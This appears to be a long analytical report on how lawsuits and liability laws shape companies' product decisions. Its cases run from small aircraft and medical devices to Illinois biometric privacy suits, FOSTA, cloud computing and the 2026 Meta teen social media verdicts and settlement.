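Lawsuits can also affect companies that have not yet been sued. To study this, Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, took a sample of large American manufacturers from the 1980s and compared what each company paid for liability insurance with its research and development spending relative to its size.

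Companies with low to moderate liability costs did more research as those costs rose, but at very high costs, further increases were associated with less research. For the average company, liability was associated with research intensity about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The relationship was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which is consistent with companies responding to design-defect claims.

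The study's main weakness is that it compares different companies in a single period, so causation could run the other way. A company that invents more puts more unfamiliar products on the market, and those may attract more suits. Related work by Viscusi and Moore gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It found higher liability costs in industries with rapid technological change and lower injury costs where companies had introduced nothing new. Viscusi later conceded in a piece for the Cato Institute that "sorting out causality remains difficult."

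People have drawn opposite lessons from these results. Galasso and Luo cite the positive average effect as evidence against the common claim that liability discourages innovation. Viscusi emphasizes that when liability is very high, companies may find it best to withdraw products or never introduce them. They disagree partly because they have different companies in mind. AI developers may also respond differently to moderate and heavy liability. Moderate liability might lead a developer to spend more on safety research, while a much heavier burden might lead it to cancel products, including some that would have been safer than the ones people already use.

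The positive result also conflicts less with the device study than it seems to, because Viscusi and Moore measured research under a general threat of liability, while Galasso and Luo measured launches during litigation. A company could respond to the threat by developing safer designs and then, once sued, delay selling them.

### Small aircraft after the 1994 law

Makers of small aircraft are the standard example of an industry at the high end of that range. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and attributed a 90 percent fall in sales of new aircraft to the increase. Owners kept flying their old planes, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. If these estimates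 are right, liability made flying more dangerous by keeping new planes off the market. But fuel prices also jumped in the same decade and there were two recessions, so liability may not explain the whole fall in sales.

Aircraft manufacturers complained that they were paying for other people's mistakes. According to Viscusi, victims or their families sued them after 90 percent of crashes, although pilot error caused 85 percent of crashes. An earlier study by Andrew Craig found that only about a third of accidents led to lawsuits, so the 90 percent figure may be too high or may describe a narrower set of crashes.

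In 1994, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. This mattered because the average small aircraft was over 24 years old, and people were still suing over planes built decades earlier.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) uses the age limit to study accidents. When a plane turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer after a crash, but the manufacturer can't redesign the plane. Any sudden change in accidents at that age should therefore come from the people who own and fly the plane. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for an accident.

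Accidents fell when a 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for planes that had reached 18 years of age. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok's 2013 post on Marginal Revolution, gives the final estimate of the reduction as 13.6 percent. An earlier version, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), put it at about 11 percent, using records on 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. The 2008 estimate was almost the same when based only on planes that turned 18 after the law passed. The paper found no effect when it repeated the test as if the law had passed in 1987, so the reduction probably isn't just something that happens to planes at that age.

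Pilots seem to have become more careful. They flew the exempt planes much less at night and retired some of them. They were also more likely to wear seat belts, file flight plans and have the planes inspected. It is less clear which accidents they avoided. The 2008 version found a decline only in minor accidents, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate that the law prevented 58 deaths a year, and the decline was implausibly large. The 2013 account describes declines in both minor and major accidents that involved no mechanical failure.

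Helland and Tabarrok's study does not establish that manufacturers' liability makes products less safe. They deliberately chose planes whose design could no longer change, so the study can't show whether the threat of suits had already led to better designs. They also warn against generalizing, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a great deal of safety information. Pilots can also reduce their own risk, for example by choosing not to fly at night. A thirteen-year-old on a social media app has less information than a pilot and probably less self-control.

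The law's effect on production is more relevant to technology companies' decisions. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small piston aircraft, and Piper had gone bankrupt. All three were building planes again soon after the law passed. It limited a maker's exposure to lawsuits over a new plane to 18 years, where previously the exposure had lasted as long as anyone flew the plane. This is only a before-and-after comparison of one industry, and a growing economy probably helped. Still, it is one of the clearest cases in which liability helped push whole products off the market and a change in the law helped bring them back. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the law even though it took away their members' right to sue, apparently because they valued new planes more.

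### Malpractice and the quality of care

The evidence from medical malpractice on whether liability makes people careful is mixed. Malpractice might seem a better test because states have changed their rules at different times and doctors constantly face the threat of suits. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, whom Helland and Tabarrok cite, found that liability substantially increases defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from suits. So liability changes what doctors do, but extra tests don't necessarily help the patient.

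Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits had significantly less patenting of medical devices afterwards than states that did not. A doctor who worries about being sued has more reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes, so a weaker threat can reduce demand for it. This supports the idea that liability encourages safer technology, even when the company that invents it is not the one being sued.

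Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found contrary evidence when they compared states that limited liability with states that did not, between 1981 and 2000. Caps on damages for pain and suffering and reforms of product liability were associated with fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor vehicle deaths. Viscusi's Cato article puts the net effect of tort reform at 24,000 fewer deaths over the two decades. One possible reason is that liability raises the price of medical care and safety equipment, so people buy less of both.

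That study counts accidental deaths in the whole population, not the results of medical treatment, so it is only indirect evidence about care. States also choose whether to reform their laws and often change several at once. A state that limits damages may differ from its neighbors in income, hospitals or dangerous jobs, and statistical controls can adjust only for differences researchers have measured. The result gives reason to doubt that more liability always improves safety, but it does not show that malpractice suits fail to improve care.

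### Differences between these industries and software

These studies are the best statistical evidence on how liability affects product decisions, but the industries they cover differ from software in ways that could make software companies respond to liability less or more strongly.

Pre-market approval is the most obvious difference. The FDA reviews riskier devices before anyone can buy them, so lawsuits add to an existing screening process. No US agency has to approve a social media app or a general-purpose chatbot before its release, so lawsuits could matter more for software. Makers of these products also lack the legal protection that comes with approval. Johnson (2026), in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, argues for reducing that protection for devices that go through an FDA program for novel products.

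Regulation also supplies plaintiffs with evidence. Evidence from the hidden FDA database suggests that lawyers bring more cases when they can look up injury reports. A regulator that collects and publishes these reports may increase the pressure from lawsuits without changing liability law. Where companies keep the reports to themselves, the threat of suits will probably be weaker than it was for medical devices.

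Most suits in these industries were also over physical injuries, where causation is easier to prove than for the psychological harms alleged against apps and chatbots. A company that expects plaintiffs to fail to prove causation has less reason to change its plans, though defending lawsuits can be expensive enough to drive a company out of a market even if it wins, as happened to DuPont.

The length of the product cycle could strengthen or weaken the effect of lawsuits. A device maker may sell the same design for years, and an airplane can fly for half a century. A software company can change its product while a case is still in discovery, usually for every user at once. Its customers have far fewer old versions, so the claims over old products that burdened Cessna should be a smaller problem. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, since the developer can't recall copies that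 other people already have.

Fast cycles also make a seven-year pause hard to imagine. A device maker can freeze one product category and carry on with the others, but an AI developer often has one main model that writes code, answers medical questions and acts as a companion to teenagers. A lawsuit over harm to teenagers could lead the developer to restrict that one use, as the narrow effects in the device study suggest. Delaying the whole model would mean giving up revenue from every other use. The device study can't show how a company would make that choice, because its defendants seldom faced it.

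Insurance is another difference. Viscusi and Moore could measure the threat of liability because manufacturers bought coverage, and each company could tell from its premiums roughly how risky insurers thought its products were. In the liability crisis of the 1980s, insurers raised their rates sharply and in extreme cases refused coverage, which put pressure even on companies that had not been sued. Many large companies pay their own claims instead of buying insurance. Without premiums to go by, they have to estimate the risk themselves, and they may not learn how far off they were until a case reaches a verdict.

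## Technology products withheld where the law made suits easier

Some statutes set damages in advance, so a company can work out what it might owe, whereas in a product liability suit it can only guess what a jury will award. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's informed written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans or similar data. The act's *Right of action* section lets anyone aggrieved by a violation sue for $1,000 if it was negligent, $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or their actual losses if those are greater.

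Few other states had a comparable law, so Illinois works as a rough experiment. If a company sells a product in Indiana but not in neighboring Illinois, bad publicity or engineering trouble can't easily explain the difference, because either would affect both states alike.

### A selfie app and a robot dog

In January 2018, a feature of Google's Arts & Culture app that matched a user's selfie with a similar face in a painting became a hit. Fox Business' *Why Google Won't Search for Art Look-Alike in Some States* reported that about 12.8 million people had downloaded the app by the end of one holiday weekend. Google did not offer the feature in Illinois or Texas and wouldn't tell reporters why. A lawyer whose firm was suing Facebook under the Illinois act thought Google was "being overly cautious." Nest, which had the same parent company as Google, also left face recognition out of the doorbells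 it sold in Illinois, as Gizmodo noted.

Illinois was the only state where Sony didn't sell its $2,900 robot dog, Aibo, according to Every Goddamn Day (2018), a Chicago newspaper columnist's blog. Aibo had a camera in its nose and learned to treat familiar people differently from strangers. On a support page quoted by Trusted Reviews, Sony said the face data might count as biometric information under Illinois law, so it had "decided to prohibit purchase and use of Aibo by residents of Illinois."

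Texas and Washington also had biometric laws in 2018, but only their attorneys general could enforce them. Boston 25 News reported that the Texas penalty was up to $25,000 per violation. Hyperallergic's *Why Google’s Art Selfie App Doesn’t Work in Texas and Illinois* reported that Google's feature seemed to work in Washington.

| State | Who could sue in 2018 | Google's art matching | Sony's Aibo |
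|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Individuals | Withheld | Withheld |
| Texas | Attorney general | Withheld | Sold |
| Washington | Attorney general | Apparently available | Sold |

Google avoided Texas even though individuals couldn't sue there, so private suits can't be the whole explanation. The laws also differ in what they cover and require. Washington's law excludes data generated from photographs, so it probably didn't cover Google's feature. Texas requires consent but not in writing, which is easier to get when a robot scans every visitor to the house.

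The fixed damages explain why a company might withhold a novelty app from an entire state. Suppose a free app attracts 100,000 users in Illinois, and its maker sees a 5 percent chance that a court will find a negligent violation against each of them. At $1,000 per violation, the expected damages are $5 million, or $50 per user, and a free app is unlikely to earn that much from people who try it for a weekend. The users can sue together in a class action, so the company faces this risk even if none of them would hire a lawyer over $1,000.

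A company can also comply with the law. In Faegre Drinker's *Want This Cute Robot Dog?* (2018), a partner at the firm called compliance "not particularly complicated." That seems right for a selfie app, which could show a consent form before the first photo. It is less convincing for Aibo, because each of the owner's guests would have to sign something.

When Google and Sony made these decisions, it was still unclear whether people could sue without having suffered any harm. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation alone was enough, in a case about a thumbprint that nobody had shown to be misused, as the National Law Review explained. Later rulings counted every scan as a separate violation, which exposed some businesses to claims in the billions of dollars. In August 2024 the state limited fixed damages to one violation per person, according to Benesch's *Illinois Amends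 Biometric Information Privacy Act to Reign in Liquidated Damages* (2024). The change matters most to employers whose workers clock in with a fingerprint every day. A selfie app would still face at least $1,000 per user, so the amendment gives its maker little reason to return to Illinois.

These examples can't show how often the law keeps products out of Illinois, because newspapers are more likely to cover a robot dog that people in Chicago can't buy than a face-recognition product sold there with a consent form.

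### Facebook's face recognition

Facebook long used face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photos. A group of Illinois lawyers brought a class action over it in 2015, and Facebook settled for $650 million. A federal judge approved the settlement in 2021, and Courthouse News' *Facial data privacy suit against Meta advances to trial* called it historic. Users who joined the claim were to receive between $200 and $400 each.

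On November 2, 2021, Facebook's newly renamed parent, Meta, announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system everywhere and delete the face data of more than a billion people (PBS, *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data*, 2021). This was a much larger retreat than Google's or Sony's. But being sued had not been enough to make Facebook stop, since it had kept using face recognition through six years of litigation.

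It is also unclear how much the settlement contributed to the shutdown. Meta cited "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules from regulators, according to Hunton's *Facebook to end use of its facial recognition system* (2021). *Facebook is purging face recognition*, a critical commentary, pointed out that the company was also trying to recover from a damaging leak of internal documents. If the Illinois act had been the only problem, Meta could have switched the system off in Illinois alone. The settlement may still have mattered outside the state, since it showed how much a similar claim elsewhere might cost.

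Texas sued about three months after the announcement. The state accused Meta of collecting biometric data illegally and of deceptive business practices, according to *Texas sues Facebook-parent Meta for allegedly collecting the ‘most intimate data’* (Vanian, 2022). In May 2022 Meta turned off face filters and avatars in Texas and Illinois but kept them available elsewhere in the country. These augmented-reality effects draw digital images over a live picture. Meta insisted that the two states' laws did not cover them, according to Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022).

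The Texas Tribune's *A Ken Paxton lawsuit is why Texans can’t access some face filters* (2022) reports that Meta withdrew the filters to "prevent meritless and distracting litigation." This is unusually direct evidence that legal risk caused the withdrawal, because the timing and the places match Meta's explanation. If Meta was right about the law, users in two states lost a harmless feature because defending it would have been a nuisance. According to the Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, Meta planned to restore the filters in both states with an opt-in screen, so that screen may have been the lasting result.

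Meta settled the Texas case in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. The settlement can't have caused the shutdown, which happened more than two years earlier, so Meta's later actions are a better test of the settlement's effect.

That October, Meta began using face recognition again, to catch scam advertisements that misuse pictures of celebrities. It compares the face in a suspected scam advertisement with the public figure's profile pictures, according to its *Testing new ways to combat scams*. The company planned to enroll about 50,000 public figures, who could opt out, and to leave out Texas, Illinois, Britain, the European Union and South Korea, according to The Star's *Facebook owner Meta restarts facial recognition tech in 'celeb-bait' crackdown* (2024). In 2025 it added Britain and later the European Union to its plans, after regulators there approved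 the trial, according to Biometric Update's *Meta fights Facebook scam ads with facial recognition*.

The worldwide halt lasted about three years, and when it ended, Meta still withheld the technology in Texas and Illinois. The new use was also much narrower than the old one. It protected public figures and did not identify ordinary users in their friends' photos.

In 2026 Meta came closer to a broader use of face recognition. The New York Times reported in February that the company planned to add it to its smart glasses, perhaps that year, so that wearers could identify the people around them. The privacy group EPIC (2026) asked federal and state authorities to keep the feature off the market. In June, WIRED found code for such a system, which Meta called NameTag internally, in the phone app that works with the glasses. Meta had added core parts of the code as early as January but apparently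 hadn't switched it on, according to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026).

Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). The digital-rights group EFF credited public pressure (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*). The speed of the removal makes that plausible, though the legal risk of having the app on phones in Illinois may also have contributed. In July, Meta's chief technology officer said the company was still exploring face recognition for the glasses, including as an aid for people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*).

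Two lawsuits followed in September. The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that families in Illinois and California sued over the glasses software, which Meta had not released. The other suit, announced by the law firm Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), accuses Meta of using Facebook and Instagram pictures without consent to develop face recognition and generative AI. Ordinary product liability plaintiffs have to wait for an injury, but the Illinois act makes suits like these possible because a violation occurs when a company collects the data, which can be long before it launches a product.

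By that September, Meta had not given up face recognition for good, despite $2 billion in settlements. The settlements may have slowed the technology's return and kept some uses out of two states. But the company was still working on a product that could identify strangers in the street, which is more intrusive than the photo tagging it had abandoned.

### Personal ads after Congress narrowed Section 230

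Lawmakers can also make suits easier by removing a protection. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which created an exception to Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. FOSTA allowed some suits by victims of sex trafficking and some state prosecutions that Section 230 had blocked. It also made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

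Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate passing the bill, before the president had signed it. It attributed the closure to the law, saying it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services." The speed of the closure is also strong evidence that the law was the reason. Many people used the section only to look for a date, but Craigslist closed all of it because it could not easily separate their ads from the illegal ones. Reddit banned several forums in the same week, including some for escorts.

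The companies reacted to a law that prosecutors and victims then hardly used. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reviewed the law in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). It found that by March 2021 prosecutors had used the new criminal provision once and one person had sought civil damages under it. Counting lawsuits would therefore badly understate the law's effect on what these companies offered.

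The same review found that sites advertising commercial sex had moved abroad, where American police had more trouble getting evidence from them. *Erased* (2020), by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, reports on a survey of sex workers. Nearly three-quarters of the online respondents said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The survey had only about a hundred online respondents, recruited through sex workers' own networks, so the percentages may not hold for sex workers in general.

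FOSTA's side effects are also hard to separate from those of the seizure of Backpage, the largest site for such advertising. Federal authorities seized the site under older statutes five days before the president signed FOSTA. Craigslist's decision can be traced to FOSTA, but what happened to sex workers afterwards probably had more than one cause.

### Cloud computing after a copyright ruling

If the threat of suits keeps products off the market, reducing that threat should bring some to market. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) tested this with a copyright case. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that stored customers' programs on its own servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued and won in 2007, but a federal appeals court in New York reversed the decision in August 2008. The ruling reassured other cloud computing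 companies, which also stored customers' files remotely.

Investors had a personal reason to care, because record companies had sued the venture investors behind Napster, the music-sharing service. Those investors settled for more than $100 million, by one estimate. After the Cablevision ruling, the shares of 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose over two days by 1.2 to 1.4 percent more than expected from the overall market's movement.

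Lerner and Rafert compared venture investment in 243 American and European cloud companies before and after the ruling, using difference-in-differences. They estimated that the ruling, together with less favorable decisions in France and Germany, increased investment in American cloud companies by $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years.

That estimate depends heavily on the method. Average investment in the American companies rose from $131.0 million a quarter to $184.7 million, an increase of about $540 million over the ten quarters, which is less than even the low estimate. The calculated effect is larger because Lerner and Rafert compared cloud investment with all venture investment in information technology, which was hurt by the financial crisis, and so in effect assumed that cloud investment would otherwise have been hurt too. A simple comparison with Europe gives a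 much smaller effect. European cloud investment grew by 27 percent over the same period, and at that rate the American companies would have received about $180 million less than they did.

The pattern of investment within the industry is more persuasive than the total. Investment rose significantly in companies that rent out storage and computing power, which customers might use to keep copyrighted films, but not in companies that sell ready-made software, which the ruling hardly affected. Investment in internet companies in general did not increase. The effect was also stronger in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the appeals court's decisions are binding.

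The European results are weaker. A Paris court ruled against Wizzgo, an online video recorder, within months of its launch in 2008 and ordered it to pay more than €440,000. Wizzgo closed, and similar French services then closed too. The ruling clearly drove products off the market, including some from companies the court hadn't ruled against. But the study found that cloud investment declined in France and Germany only relative to the rest of the European Union. The data show no such investment in either country before the rulings and very little afterwards, so the result rests on a few deals.

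An industry association partly funded the research. Its members included Google and Microsoft, according to IP-Watch's *Less copyright liability seen boosting cloud computing investment* (2011), and both companies stood to gain from weaker copyright claims. The study also measures investment in young companies, which is only indirect evidence about decisions to release products. Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that more investment is not necessarily better for society, since they did not measure any loss to film studios and other creators.

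### What made these threats effective

Under the Illinois act, unlike in an ordinary injury suit, plaintiffs don't have to prove harm, and damages grow in proportion to the number of users. American copyright law similarly allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company willfully infringes. A company can therefore estimate its potential liability before launch, and more popular products face larger claims. New Mexico's consumer-protection law also sets penalties per violation, and the state has used it against Meta.

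Clear rules also help a law restrain companies, but they don't seem to be essential. The Illinois act requires companies to get written consent, so a company that wants to stay in the state knows what to do. FOSTA was much vaguer about what a website had to do to avoid liability, and Craigslist responded by closing its whole personals section. Meta turned off its filters while maintaining that the law did not apply to them. A company may drop a feature that earns little simply because it can't be sure of winning a lawsuit.

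The companies also lost little by withholding these products. Google kept the rest of its app running in Illinois, Craigslist kept its job and apartment listings, and Meta could turn off a filter in two states and leave it on in the other forty-eight. Sony withheld a whole product, but only from one state. Facebook's face recognition was the most valuable of these features, and the company kept it through years of litigation and, after dropping it, later began to bring it back.

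None of these was a classic product liability case, because nobody had to show that Aibo was badly designed or that a selfie had caused an injury.

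## What social media verdicts and settlements required companies to change

The lawsuits over teenagers and social media do challenge the design of a product. The first reached juries in 2026, and that August Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18 in most of the United States. Private plaintiffs and state governments both won cases, but as far as is publicly known, the private plaintiffs got only money, while the states also got changes to the apps.

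### The March verdicts

On March 24, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, according to PPC Land. The jury's $375 million penalty was the maximum the law allows, at $5,000 per violation. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that the jury concluded Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused.

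A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman known in court as K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her lawyers, unlike New Mexico's, had to persuade the jury that the companies had injured her in particular.

The $6 million verdict did not require either company to change its app. The sum is also very small for Meta, which brought in more than $200 billion in 2025 (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*), or about $6 million every 16 minutes. The verdict mattered because thousands of other people and school districts have filed similar suits, and a thousand awards of the same size would total $6 billion.

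A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict there against Meta and YouTube (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)), and YouTube followed within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). Neither appeal appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

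### New Mexico's order in August

New Mexico had also accused Meta of creating a public nuisance, and a judge decided that part of the case. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, as Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, reported. He also ordered Meta to

- limit the hours teenagers spend on Facebook and Instagram each month
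- restrict notifications
- control contact between adults and minors more tightly
- add safeguards to its AI chatbots
- improve its review of reports of child sexual abuse material.

*New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the measures run for five years. PPC Land puts the usage limit at 90 hours a month for each account belonging to someone under 18. That averages three hours a day, although a teenager could presumably spend six hours on the app one day and none the next.

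This order is stronger evidence of a court's power than a settlement would be, because Meta had not agreed to any of it. But it covers a state of only about two million people, and it is unclear how far Meta has complied. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reviewed the state's cases against Meta in October and mentioned no appeal against the order.

### What Meta agreed to change

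The federal trial began in Oakland on August 18, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were suing under their consumer-protection laws. A total of 29 states also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent (Reuters, *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement*, 2026).

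Meta signed a settlement a week into the trial, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a consent judgment on August 26. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately, and Florida and New Mexico did not join. Meta denied wrongdoing.

The table gives the main changes for users aged 13 to 17, based mostly on PPC Land's reading of the court documents.

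| Change | Exceptions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook | Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count; a parent can raise the limit | Late February 2027 |
| No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Messaging and settings still work; a parent can lift the block | Late February 2027 |
| No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Urgent security notices | Late February 2027 |
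| No push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, August 15 to June 15 | Direct messages and security notices; a parent can adjust the hours | Late February 2027 |
| Hidden counts of likes and reactions | A parent can restore them | Late February 2027 |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Cartoon, animal and ordinary makeup effects | Late February 2027 |
| Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice after every 15 minutes without a break | Meta can redesign them | Late December 2026 |
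| Option of a chronological feed from accounts the teenager follows | The personalized feed remains the default | Late December 2026 |

Several rules make the two-hour limit harder to get around. The limit applies to all of a teenager's linked accounts together, and Meta must use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to look for accounts the teenager hasn't linked. When time runs out, Meta can't suggest that the teenager send messages or watch a long video instead. A parent who allows more time has to choose whether the change lasts for a day, a week, 30 days or indefinitely.

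The exemption for long videos leaves a gap, because a teenager who has spent two hours on short clips can still watch one 25-minute video after another. Meta can't make a video qualify by stringing short clips together or padding it with a still image. But the exemption gives the company a reason to steer teenagers toward longer videos, where it can still show them advertisements. The exemption for messaging is easier to defend, since teenagers also use messaging to reach their families.

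The effect of the limits also depends heavily on parents. Teenagers can't loosen the limits themselves, and a parent can do so only after the two link their accounts. The parent can then see how long the teenager spends on the app, who their connections are and who messages them. Some teenagers will accept the two-hour limit to avoid that. Others may persuade a parent to switch it off permanently.

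### Checking ages

The limits only help if Meta knows who is under 18. Until now, it has largely relied on the birth date a user enters. By August 2027, it must check or estimate the age of every user in the participating states, including adults, with at least one method of age assurance. It can buy a method from another company or build its own.

The settlement limits how often Meta can mistake a minor for an adult:

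| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company, within one year | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| Built by Meta, within one year | 7 percent | 14 percent |
| Built by Meta, within two years | 5 percent | 10 percent |

At the 10 percent limit, one in ten users aged 16 or 17 could still have adult accounts, not counting those who trick the system. If Meta builds its own method, it gets weaker targets but loses a legal presumption that it has complied.

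There is no matching limit on how often Meta can mistake adults for teenagers. EFF (2026) criticizes this omission, noting that misclassified adults get only a right to appeal. Meta therefore has good reason to treat users as teenagers when their age is in doubt. New users whose age Meta hasn't assessed within 14 days also get most of the teenage restrictions, even if they say they are adults.

Meta must also look harder for children under 13, who aren't allowed on either app. It has a year to build a prototype model that identifies them and two years to run it on every account. After the first year, Meta sets its own target for how many accounts to remove, which gives it a reason to aim low, though the auditor tells the states whether the target is reasonable. If Meta misses the target, it only has to provide an explanation and a plan to change the model.

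### Who checks, and when the terms end

An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance each year for five years and can examine internal documents and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to prepare a plan to fix it, and the auditor has to approve the plan. The auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

The public will see less of the audit findings than the states will. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) cites Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, as saying that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The auditor must publish a summary of each report, but the first summary is more than a year away. Researchers who want to know whether hiding like counts makes teenagers less anxious may need other evidence.

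The daily limit and the night block, the two terms most likely to reduce the time teenagers spend on the apps, last five years and end by February 2032. Most other terms last ten years, until August 2036. If rivals accept similar rules, the limit and the block will become stricter and last the full ten years. The limit would fall to one hour on each app and two hours in total, and the block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

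Stricter limits replace Meta's weaker ones only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent obligations. Each company can do so by signing an agreement, becoming subject to a law or adopting the rules voluntarily with an auditor's certification. All three must also accept age checks at least as strict as Meta's and five years of audits.

A new app counts as a rival once it has at least 5 million monthly teenage users in the United States who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it. The definition excludes products that are mainly for messaging, gaming or talking to an AI chatbot, so if teenagers leave Instagram at night to talk to a chatbot, the arrangement does not cover that use.

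Meta publicly urged its competitors to adopt the same rules, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another" (Meta, 2026). That may be true, but common rules would also serve Meta's interests. Calvert points out in an analysis for AEI that Meta would suffer less of a competitive disadvantage if rivals adopted them. According to the Free Speech Center, Meta said the ban on cosmetic filters made sense whatever rivals did, while the night block would work better if the whole industry adopted it.

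This fits the economic prediction that competition makes costly restraint harder. Meta accepted low-cost changes for ten years without conditions. For changes that reduce the time people spend on its platforms, it got an earlier end date and weaker limits unless its competitors joined.

### What the settlement leaves alone

The settlement addresses only some of the four groups of features that Massachusetts challenged in its own suit. It mutes many notifications. Teenagers can switch off autoplay, but it is on by default. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that infinite scroll remains, and the new pauses only interrupt it. None of the announced terms restricts disappearing stories or unpredictably timed rewards.

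Meetali Jain, whose organization Tech Justice Law brings cases against technology companies, complained that the settlement relies too much on parents and not enough on changing the algorithms that keep children on the apps. Her criticism seems fair, since the personalized feed stays on unless someone turns it off. Meta must offer teenagers the chronological feed soon after they open an account and every 90 days after that, without favoring either answer, but it is unclear how many will accept.

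Some terms also continue existing practice. Meta introduced restricted Teen Accounts in 2024, before any of the verdicts, and had rules on cosmetic filters for teenagers as early as 2019. The daily limit and the night block require a bigger change, because teenagers will no longer be able to dismiss them without a parent.

On the product side, the announced terms require only feature changes and age limits. None requires Meta to withdraw a product or delay the next one. Even New Mexico's order on AI chatbots requires safeguards rather than a halt.

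### How $17.1 billion became $18 billion

The states announced a settlement of up to $17.1 billion, while Meta put it at about $18 billion. The difference is mainly Texas's separate deal, worth just over $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds that deal to the main agreement and gets roughly $18 billion. The Texas deal also includes a two-hour daily limit and stricter age checks, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

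The sums in the court documents, as PPC Land lists them, make it possible to check the states' figure:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed installments | $11.66 billion |
| Ten installments that depend on rivals | $5.02 billion |
| Older claims over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data | $0.46 billion |
| **Subtotal** | **$17.14 billion** |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.08 billion |
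| Texas's separate settlement | just over $1 billion |
| **Total** | **about $18.2 billion** |

The states' $17.1 billion matches the subtotal, so they seem to have left out their legal costs. Without the conditional installments, the subtotal is $12.1 billion, which the states called the guaranteed minimum. Meta lists $12.7 billion as guaranteed and $5.3 billion as conditional, which doesn't exactly match the documents. It may have divided the Texas money between the two categories.

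Meta owes the conditional $5 billion only if its rivals adopt the time limits and the larger ones also owe comparable payments to the states. The states therefore have a strong financial reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube next. Meta has appealed to its competitors to sign, even though success could cost it $5 billion and tighten its own limits. Either it expects to lose more than that if teenagers move to other apps, or it doubts that all three competitors will ever sign.

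### What Meta had done by December

The first deadline for the new product features, which covers the pauses and the chronological feed, falls in late December 2026, so 2026 is too early to look for an effect on teenagers.

Two other deadlines had passed. Meta had to pay the first guaranteed installment, the states' legal costs and the $459 million for the Cambridge Analytica claims by September 26. Hendricks wrote in October that Meta had paid the $459 million, but this may have meant only that Meta had agreed to pay it. Meta and the states also had until about October 26 to choose the auditor. Neither side seems to have announced a choice, though they may still have met the deadline.

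### The $25 billion privacy penalty

On October 21, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy. The award, the largest of the year, was unrelated to the design of apps for teenagers. New Mexico had sued in 2021 over events that included the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles.

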